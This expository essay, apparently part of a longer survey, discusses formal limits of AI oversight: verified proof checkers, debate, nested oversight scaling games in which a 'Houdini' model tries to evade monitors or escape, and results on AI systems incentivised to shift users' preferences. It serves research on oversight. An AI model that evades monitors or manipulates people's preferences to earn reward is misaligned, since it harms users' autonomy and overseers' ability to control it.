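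The ability to run any program also doesn't make a system modify itself. An interpreter can run any program in its language while its own code stays the same. Nothing in the argument shows that developers would need a supervisor that rewrites itself, let alone one that might make itself worse. The tower can end in a fixed program, and the persistence theorem doesn't rule out certifying one. Nayebi's theorem about overseers with oracles doesn't rule it out either, because it concerns arbitrary agents. Unless we grant the premise about supervisors, no theorem supports the claim that oversight can never be certified.

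### Small checkers for powerful provers

A fixed program can check work that it could never have produced. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) gives the example of the Lean proof checker, which goes line by line through mathematical proofs found by an AI system called AlphaProof Nexus. Some machine-made proofs are very hard for people to follow. An earlier system, AlphaGeometry, solved one Olympiad problem in more than a hundred steps. A proof checker can still confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, because that doesn't require understanding why the proof works or knowing how it was found.

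Software developers use the same idea in *proof-carrying code*, in which a program comes with a proof of its safety. Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that an AI under this rule can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. Gumbau Mezquita also objects that the checking step has no general guarantee of correctness, but a fixed checker is a single program, so it needs only a proof about that program.

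Such a proof exists for Milawa, a theorem prover that Davis and Myreen (2015) describe in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*. Its core, or kernel, has 1,700 lines of code. About 800 of these form a simple checker that accepts only proofs with every step written out. Since such proofs are very long, Milawa replaces this checker with successively more powerful ones, ten times in all. The final checker accepts large steps, such as simplifying a formula with a set of known rules.

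Each time a new checker is due to replace the current one, the current checker first has to accept a proof of the *fidelity claim*. This claim is that if the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, the formula also has a fully written-out proof that the original checker would accept.

Milawa is therefore a chain in which each checker approves a more capable successor. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because the fidelity claim is only that the formulas are provable, not that they are true. Unlike theories under descending trust, the checkers also don't have to get weaker. Each can accept everything the original accepts, usually with a much shorter proof.

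The whole chain depends on the original checker. By Gödel's second theorem, Milawa's logic can't prove its own consistency, so Davis and Myreen verified the kernel in a different theorem prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's code follows this logic, and that the system running the kernel, which consists of 8,200 lines of machine code, executes it correctly. These results imply that Milawa never accepts a false statement as proved when it runs on this system.

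The chain of checks ends in four things that people trust although the project doesn't verify them: a formal model of the processor's instructions, 200 lines of C code, the physical hardware and HOL4. People may have good reasons to doubt any of them, but none is a general AI that needs another AI to oversee it.

A more serious limitation of proof checking for AI oversight is that someone has to state formally what the AI must not do, and the AI has to find a proof that it won't do it. *FormalJudge* uses language models to translate requirements into formal specifications, so that a formal check can replace a language model's judgement. The translation may be wrong, and people may be slow to notice because, as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* points out, they are less inclined to check a certified claim than an unverified one.

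A weak overseer can also check some claims without a complete proof. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with a trillion steps. The judge asks both for the state of the calculation halfway through. If their answers differ, they disagree about the first half, and otherwise about the second half. The judge then repeats the question for the disputed half. After about 40 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The judge reaches the right answer if one of the AIs is honest and knows the calculation.

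Most questions don't break down so neatly. Still, in experiments cited in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single AI that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. For a single AI, the paper proposes that people accept an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is 1/2 and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 of them.

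### Who certifies the evaluator?

The claim about justification doesn't depend on computability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes evaluators by the inputs they can tell apart. An evaluator that can't distinguish two inputs has to give the same verdict on both.

In one example, the inputs are worked solutions to a problem. The reasoning is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible inputs. A judge that reads only the final answer sorts them into ten pairs, one for each digit. It gives an AI a solution and checks whether the AI sends back one with the same final answer. An AI that misreads 8 as 3 will fail, because it responds in the same way to two answers the judge can tell apart. But an AI that also reads the reasoning can pass by acting as if it read only the answers. If the judge tests every input, a pass therefore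 shows that the AI makes at least the distinctions the judge makes, but can't rule out that it makes others.

Someone might also want to evaluate the judge. Showing that it makes all the distinctions its job requires would take a sharper evaluator, which would raise the same question again. Mahran points out that this chain doesn't have to be infinite. In the example, each sharper evaluator sorts the inputs into more groups, so after at most ten steps the chain reaches one that separates all 20. The problem is that the chain has no *grounding*, meaning that at each step the certifying evaluator has no certificate of its own.

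This argument is valid, but it applies to far more than AI. A laboratory can calibrate a thermometer against a better one, but then the accuracy of the better one is also open to question. In any finite chain of AIs, people or thermometers, at least one member has not been certified by a better one. That rules out one kind of certainty, but it doesn't imply that the evaluators are wrong or that people have no reason to rely on them.

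We can also learn about an evaluator by proving things about it instead of testing it. For example, a short proof shows that a program that compares texts letter by letter can tell any two different texts apart, and checking this proof doesn't require an evaluator that can make finer distinctions. Mahran acknowledges that a system that can copy its input makes every possible distinction between inputs without necessarily being competent at anything. It is harder to establish whether such an evaluator draws the right conclusions from the differences it can detect.

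The theory is more useful as a guide to choosing evaluators. Adding an evaluator lets a group distinguish more inputs only if the new evaluator separates two inputs that no existing member separates. In the example, adding a judge that reads only the reasoning would let the two judges together separate all 20 inputs, while adding a copy of the first judge would not help. A source of information that the AI can't influence, such as a log it can't write to, also limits what the AI can hide.

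### A person who consults copies of the same process

Some proposals make the chain part of the design. In 2016 Paul Christiano described HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", as a way to define what a person would conclude with almost unlimited help. The person answers questions and can consult a machine, which answers each question exactly as the person would if they could consult the machine.

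This definition is an equation. Let H(q, M) be the answer the person gives to question q when they have access to a machine M. Then a machine A is a version of HCH if A(q) = H(q, A) for every q. In other words, A is a fixed point of the rule that turns any machine M into "the person with access to M".

The number of solutions depends on how the person uses the machine. If the person asks the machine the same yes-or-no question they were asked and then gives the opposite answer, the equation has no solution, as with the red and green box. If the person always passes the question on and repeats the machine's answer, every machine is a solution.

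A solution to the equation can also be bad. Suppose some message would persuade anyone who reads it to repeat it in reply to every question. If the person consults the machine before every answer, a machine that always returns this message satisfies the equation. Its answers always match the person's, even though the person would never have come up with the message alone.

A finite budget makes the answers well defined, assuming the person would always answer the same question in the same way. Let A₀(q) be the person's answer without help, and let Aₙ₊₁(q) = H(q, Aₙ). Each machine is defined by the one before it, so there is exactly one machine for each budget n.

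For example, a person who can add only two numbers at a time could add a list of 1,024 numbers by asking the machine for the sum of each half. Each copy of the person does the same, and a copy that receives a single number returns it. A budget of ten is enough because halving 1,024 ten times leaves 1. With this strategy, every chain of questions ends at a single number, so even the original equation has only one solution for these lists.

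Random stopping lets two grounded FairBots cooperate, but it is less reliable here because each person may ask several questions. If everyone who consults the machine asks two questions, the process is certain to end only if each copy has at least a 50% chance of having to answer without help.

A budget doesn't guarantee correct answers, because one copy could still make a mistake or write a harmful message that the others pass on. The process is also too large to carry out with people. If each person asks ten questions and the budget is ten, it takes more than 11 billion copies. Practical versions train AI models instead. *Iterated amplification*, for example, builds a training signal for hard questions by combining answers to easier ones. If a model learns to imitate the combined answers imperfectly, the next round builds on its mistakes.

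### How errors build up along a chain

The real difficulty with a long chain of overseers is that errors accumulate. Milawa's ten replacements don't make it less reliable, because each has a proof. But if each step only usually works, the chance that all of them work falls with every added step. Five independent steps that each succeed with probability 0.9 all succeed with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. For the whole chain to succeed with probability 0.9, each step would need a probability of about 0.98.

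Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate success rates for *nested* oversight. In this scheme, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. They had language models play four games between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to defeat oversight:

- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them.
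- In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer after hearing two opposing debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a hidden flaw in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" measures skill with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. It estimates how skill in each role depends on a model's general ability, then calculates the success rate for a chain with the best number of steps. When the final AI is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimates are 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's higher figure is no better in practice, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

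Adding steps narrows the gap at each step but gives the chain more chances to fail. Suppose that general ability and skill at the game rise together, point for point, and that the final AI is again 400 points ahead in general ability. If Guards are 400 points better at the game than Houdinis of equal general ability, the paper's formula gives a success rate of 50% with one step, 58% with two and 56% with three. Without that advantage, the success rate is 9% with one step and 6% with two. More steps therefore help only if the task already favours the overseer.

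Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, with models prompted to play the Houdini, and calculated the results for chains. The models, such as GPT-4o, were far weaker than today's. Both overseers and the systems they oversee have improved since, so current rates could be higher or lower.

They also warn that failures at different steps may not be independent. If each of five steps fails 10% of the time, the chain succeeds 90% of the time if the failures always happen together, but only 50% of the time if no two ever do. Tests of single steps can also be too optimistic because they use a trusted overseer. In a real chain, the overseer may have a small, undetected flaw from an earlier step and do worse at the next one.

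Developers can make each step more reliable by using several overseers. If two overseers each independently miss 10% of failures, both miss only 1%, and five such steps all succeed about 95% of the time. However, if either overseer can stop the process, there will be more false alarms. Independence may also be hard to achieve. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that researchers have begun to improve AI evaluators with the same loops that those evaluators supervise, which could give an evaluator and the system it checks the same blind spots.

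## Can an AI follow orders or values that refer back to themselves?

An overseer has to check an AI's behaviour against some standard, usually people's orders or values. According to three objections to alignment, these standards undermine themselves. The first objection is that an AI can neither obey nor disobey certain orders. The second is that an AI that wants whatever people want has no definite goal if what people want depends on the AI. The third is that an AI unsure of its values needs a rule for acting under uncertainty, then a rule for choosing that rule, and so on.

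### An order to disobey

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines giving the order "Disobey!" to an AI that follows commands literally. If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed.

An ordinary order comes with a condition for obeying it. For example, an AI obeys "Close the window" if and only if it closes the window. Let D be the order "Do not obey this order". The AI obeys D if and only if it does not obey D, which is the liar sentence with "obeyed" in place of "true". The argument has the four premises of any diagonal argument:

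- orders can refer to orders;
- D's condition swaps "obeyed" and "disobeyed";
- the AI must either obey or disobey each order;
- the AI must obey every order that anyone can express.

Since these lead to a contradiction, no AI can obey every order in a language that can express D.

This conclusion is correct, but it doesn't need self-reference. An AI that is supposed to obey everything also can't obey "Draw a four-sided triangle", or both "Open the door" and "Keep the door shut". Yampolskiy rightly distinguishes "Disobey!" from the triangle order. An AI definitely fails to obey the triangle order, whereas nothing it does would count as obeying or disobeying "Disobey!".

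The paradox also applies to only one of the four kinds of control that *On Controllability of AI* describes. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for orders, because it has concluded that a workout would be good for them.

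Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is that a superintelligent adviser would be of little use unless its values differed from ours, so following its advice would mean giving up control. No theorem supports this, and the premise is doubtful. A doctor who shares a patient's wish to get well can still give useful advice, because the doctor knows more about how to achieve it. The paper treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between the two extremes and offers no separate proof about them. The paradox rules out full control of AI only if full control means obeying every order anyone can put into words.

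### Orders without a value

Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) answers the liar paradox by dropping the premise that every sentence is true or false. It builds up the meaning of "true" in stages.

1. At the start, "true" is undefined for every sentence. Sentences that don't use the word, such as "Snow is white", get their values from the facts.
2. At the next stage, "true" applies to the sentences that came out true and not to those that came out false. This gives a value to "'Snow is white' is true".
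3. The process repeats, through infinitely many stages if necessary, until a stage adds nothing new.

A compound sentence gets a value as soon as its parts determine one. "A or B" is true once A is true, even if B is undefined, while the negation of an undefined sentence stays undefined. Under these rules, giving an undefined sentence a value never changes the value of a sentence that already has one. Values can therefore only accumulate, and because the language has a fixed set of sentences, the process must eventually stop. It stops at a fixed point, where "true" applies to exactly the sentences that are true. This is the least fixed point, because every other fixed point keeps its values and adds more.

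Kripke calls a sentence *grounded* if it gets a value in this process. The liar is not grounded, and no fixed point gives it a value. "This sentence is true" is also not grounded, but some fixed points make it true and others make it false.

The same construction works for orders. Whether an action the AI is considering would obey "Close the window" depends only on that action, so the order gets a value in the first round. "Obey Ben's orders" gets a value once the values of Ben's orders are known. D never gets a value. With n orders, the AI needs at most n rounds, because each round settles at least one order until no more can be settled.

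An AI can't tell from an order's wording alone whether it is paradoxical. In an example by Kripke, Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Both remarks are ordinary, but if Nixon's other assertions are evenly split between true and false, and Jones says nothing else about Watergate, both remarks are true if and only if they are false. Orders can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Anna tells a robot "Do what Ben tells you", and Ben tells it "Don't do what Anna tells you". If there are no other orders, the robot obeys Anna if and only if it obeys Ben, and obeys Ben if and only if it doesn't obey Anna. Anna's order would have caused no paradox if Ben had asked for a cup of tea, so the AI has to examine its orders together.

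Leaving an order without a value doesn't tell the AI what to do. A sensible rule would be to set aside any order that gets no value whatever the AI does, ask the person what they meant, and carry on with the other orders. This gives up very little control. D doesn't favour any action over any other, so the person who gave it doesn't miss out on a result they asked for. D also can't interfere with an order to shut down. The shutdown order doesn't mention other orders, so it gets its value in the first round, and later rounds can't change that value. (Someone could still give an order that conflicts with shutting down, but the AI needs a rule about priorities to deal with that, whether or not any order refers to itself.)

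Kripke notes that someone who follows the theory's rules can't express the fact that an ungrounded sentence is not true, because that statement is undefined too. If the language could express it, the strong liar would bring back the contradiction. The corresponding order is "Disobey this order or set it aside", which an AI seems to obey by setting it aside. This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete record of which orders the AI obeyed, but the AI can still ask what the person meant and carry on. The objection therefore holds against unlimited obedience, which few developers would want anyway.

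### Wanting what the other wants

An AI that aims at whatever its user wants seems to need no orders. But if the user relies on the AI's judgement when deciding what to want, the AI's goal partly refers to itself.

Economists have studied the same structure in altruism. *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* presents it as a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other, so Romeo's happiness depends on Juliet's and hers depends on his. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks when such a system gives each person a definite utility for every way of dividing the goods.

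Suppose an AI assistant and its user are comparing plans. Let x be a plan's score by the assistant's own standards and y its score by the user's own tastes. The assistant's overall valuation u also includes half of the user's valuation v, and the user's includes 0.4 of the assistant's:

u = x + 0.5v
v = y + 0.4u

Substituting the second equation into the first gives u = x + 0.5y + 0.2u, so u = 1.25x + 0.625y. Similarly, v = 0.5x + 1.25y. A plan with x = 2 and y = 4 has u = 5 and v = 6, which satisfies both equations. Following the loop step by step gives the same answer, because each trip around it multiplies an effect by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25.

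With weights a and b in place of 0.5 and 0.4, u = (x + ay)/(1 − ab). If a and b are positive, the loop settles exactly when ab is below 1. If ab is above 1, the equations still have a solution, but it can give a lower value to a plan that is better by both sides' own standards. For example, with a = b = 2, u = −(x + 2y)/3. *Mutually altruistic trends in resources allocation* reports that the transition point Bergstrom found for altruists also occurs in relationships that are not altruistic.

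For a larger group, there is only one solution if the weights each member puts on the others add up to less than 1. Suppose there were two solutions, and pick the member whose utility differs most between them, by an amount d. This difference can come only from the other members' utilities, none of which differs by more than d. Since the weights on them add up to less than 1, the difference would have to be smaller than d, which is a contradiction. Bergstrom uses a more general version of this condition, which also covers an endless sequence of generations that care about one another.

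Suppose neither side has any standards of its own, so that u = v and v = u. Any number satisfies these equations for any plan, so every ranking of the plans is consistent and nothing favours one over another. Two friends choosing a restaurant have the same problem if each insists on going wherever the other prefers. If both sides keep some standards of their own but still give the other's valuation full weight, then u = x + v and v = y + u, which have no solution unless x + y = 0.

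Trouble can start well before deference is total. Suppose the assistant's valuation is 1% its own leaning and 99% the user's valuation, while the user's is 10% their own taste and 90% the assistant's valuation. The solution is then about 9% the assistant's leaning and 91% the user's taste. If the user gives the assistant's valuation 99% weight, the split is about even. At 99.9%, the assistant's leaning makes up 91% of the result, although the assistant is as deferential as before. Each case has exactly one fixed point, but a slight bias in the assistant can largely determine it if the user trusts the assistant enough.

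### Preferences that the AI helps to form

These equations treat the user's tastes as fixed, but an AI that someone consults every day may change those too. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people partly construct their preferences when they interact with an AI, rather than just revealing them. A test that measures only how well an AI satisfies expressed preferences may therefore fail to distinguish an AI that respects its users' choices from one that gets their approval by changing what they want.

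*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes formal work on this problem. Research from 2022 showed how a recommender system can gain an incentive to shift its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Work from 2024 extended the analysis to reinforcement learning in general, using models in which the AI can influence changes in a person's reward function.

For example, suppose a video service pleases people who like documentaries 60% of the time and people who like quiz shows 95% of the time. If its developers reward it for satisfied users, it earns more by turning documentary lovers into quiz-show fans. The converts may be glad of the change, although their former selves would have objected. A documentary lover who gets documentaries and a quiz-show fan who gets quiz shows are both at a fixed point, but the reward favors the second. An oracle AI can similarly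 choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts.

Economic efficiency doesn't settle which preferences should count. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) studies people who affect one another only through their levels of well-being. If these effects don't reinforce themselves, the results are efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without making someone else worse off. But this takes as given how each person's well-being responds, and an influential AI might change that.

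Developers could aim at the preferences people had before they used the AI, but people also change for good reasons. *Constructive Alignment* warns that preferences recorded at one moment may misrepresent someone's longer-term commitments, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that a system tied to old preferences will fit a changing world less and less well. The second paper also cites a 2026 proposal by Kanwal and Tran to treat alignment as the problem of regulating how AI influences the way human preferences evolve. That seems to be the right problem, but a regulator would need a standard for acceptable influence, and AI could influence people's views about that standard too.

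None of this work proves that alignment is impossible. The formal results show that some ways of rewarding an AI give it a reason to change people's preferences. Developers can change the reward, but they still have to decide which changes to count as improvements.

### Rules for choosing rules

An AI that is unsure what matters might maximise expected value, or it might give extra weight to bad outcomes. If it is unsure which of these rules is right, it needs a second rule for weighing them, and it may be unsure about that one too. Some philosophers conclude that an agent uncertain at every level can't be guided by its values.

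Philip Trammell showed that the regress can converge. Suppose an act is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. Rule E values an act at its expected value. Rule C, more cautious, averages the expected value and the worst possible value. The agent gives each rule a probability of 50%. At each level after the first, it applies both rules to the two values from the previous level.

| Level | Value by rule E | Value by rule C |
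|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.3438 | 0.3281 |
| 4 | 0.3359 | 0.3320 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both values approach 1/3. If the alternative is certain to be worth 0.34, the agent can stop at level 4, where the alternative is better under both rules. If the alternative is worth exactly 1/3, the agent can't detect the tie at any level, but a short proof establishes it.

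Trammell's theorem requires a finite number of rules, each of which gives every act a definite value that varies continuously with the values the rule receives. The same rule must be correct at every level, so that the agent's probabilities for the rules stay the same from one level to the next. When the values at one level differ, the values at the next must lie strictly between the lowest and the highest of them.

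The lowest value then rises from level to level and the highest falls, so each approaches a limit. If the two limits were different, applying the rules once more at the limit would raise the lowest value by a definite amount. By continuity, the lowest value would rise by nearly as much at levels close enough to the limit, and so would pass its own limit. That is impossible, so the two limits must be equal. A second theorem doesn't need continuity or the same rule at every level, but its hierarchy continues through infinite ordinals, so no computer could work through it level by level.

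The requirement that values lie strictly in between excludes rules that Trammell calls "stubborn", such as judging every act by its worst possible outcome. Suppose act A has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, while act B is certain to be worth 0.0001. At every level, the agent gives 99% probability to the expected-value rule and 1% to the worst-case rule. Under the expected-value rule, A is worth 0.99 on level 1, 0.9801 on level 2 and 0.99^k on level k. By level 917, A is worth less than B, so the worst-case rule determines the choice even though the agent gives it only 1% probability. If the agent also gives some probability to a best-case rule, the range of values never shrinks. Trammell was not willing to rule out stubborn rules completely, but showed that values still converge if levels without them keep recurring.

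Another objection rests on a case from the philosopher William MacAskill, in which two acts swap values at every level, without end, if the agent rescales the values after each step. Trammell replies that the agent may not rescale one level separately, because a value at any level represents how good the act would be for someone who knew the right rule at that level. The reply blocks the example, but it assumes that all the rules measure value on a common scale.

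Other philosophers don't think the regress needs an infinite calculation. Some hold that an agent with limited time has done enough if it tries its best. Others hold that at least one rule applies to every agent, whatever the agent believes. An AI's designers can end the regress in practice by programming a rule that the AI follows without first deciding whether to follow it. No theorem rules this out, although the rule may be bad.

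Even where the regress converges, the result depends on the probabilities the agent initially gives the rules. Any value that all the rules assign to an act is a fixed point, because every rule assigns 0.3 to an act that is certain to be worth 0.3. In the example with rules E and C, an agent that gives rule E a probability of 90% ends up valuing the gamble at about 0.45, while one that gives it 50% ends up at about 0.33. If they are offered a certain 0.4 in place of the gamble, the first agent keeps the gamble and the second takes the 0.4. Both have followed the regress to its limit, and the procedure gives neither a reason to change its starting probabilities.
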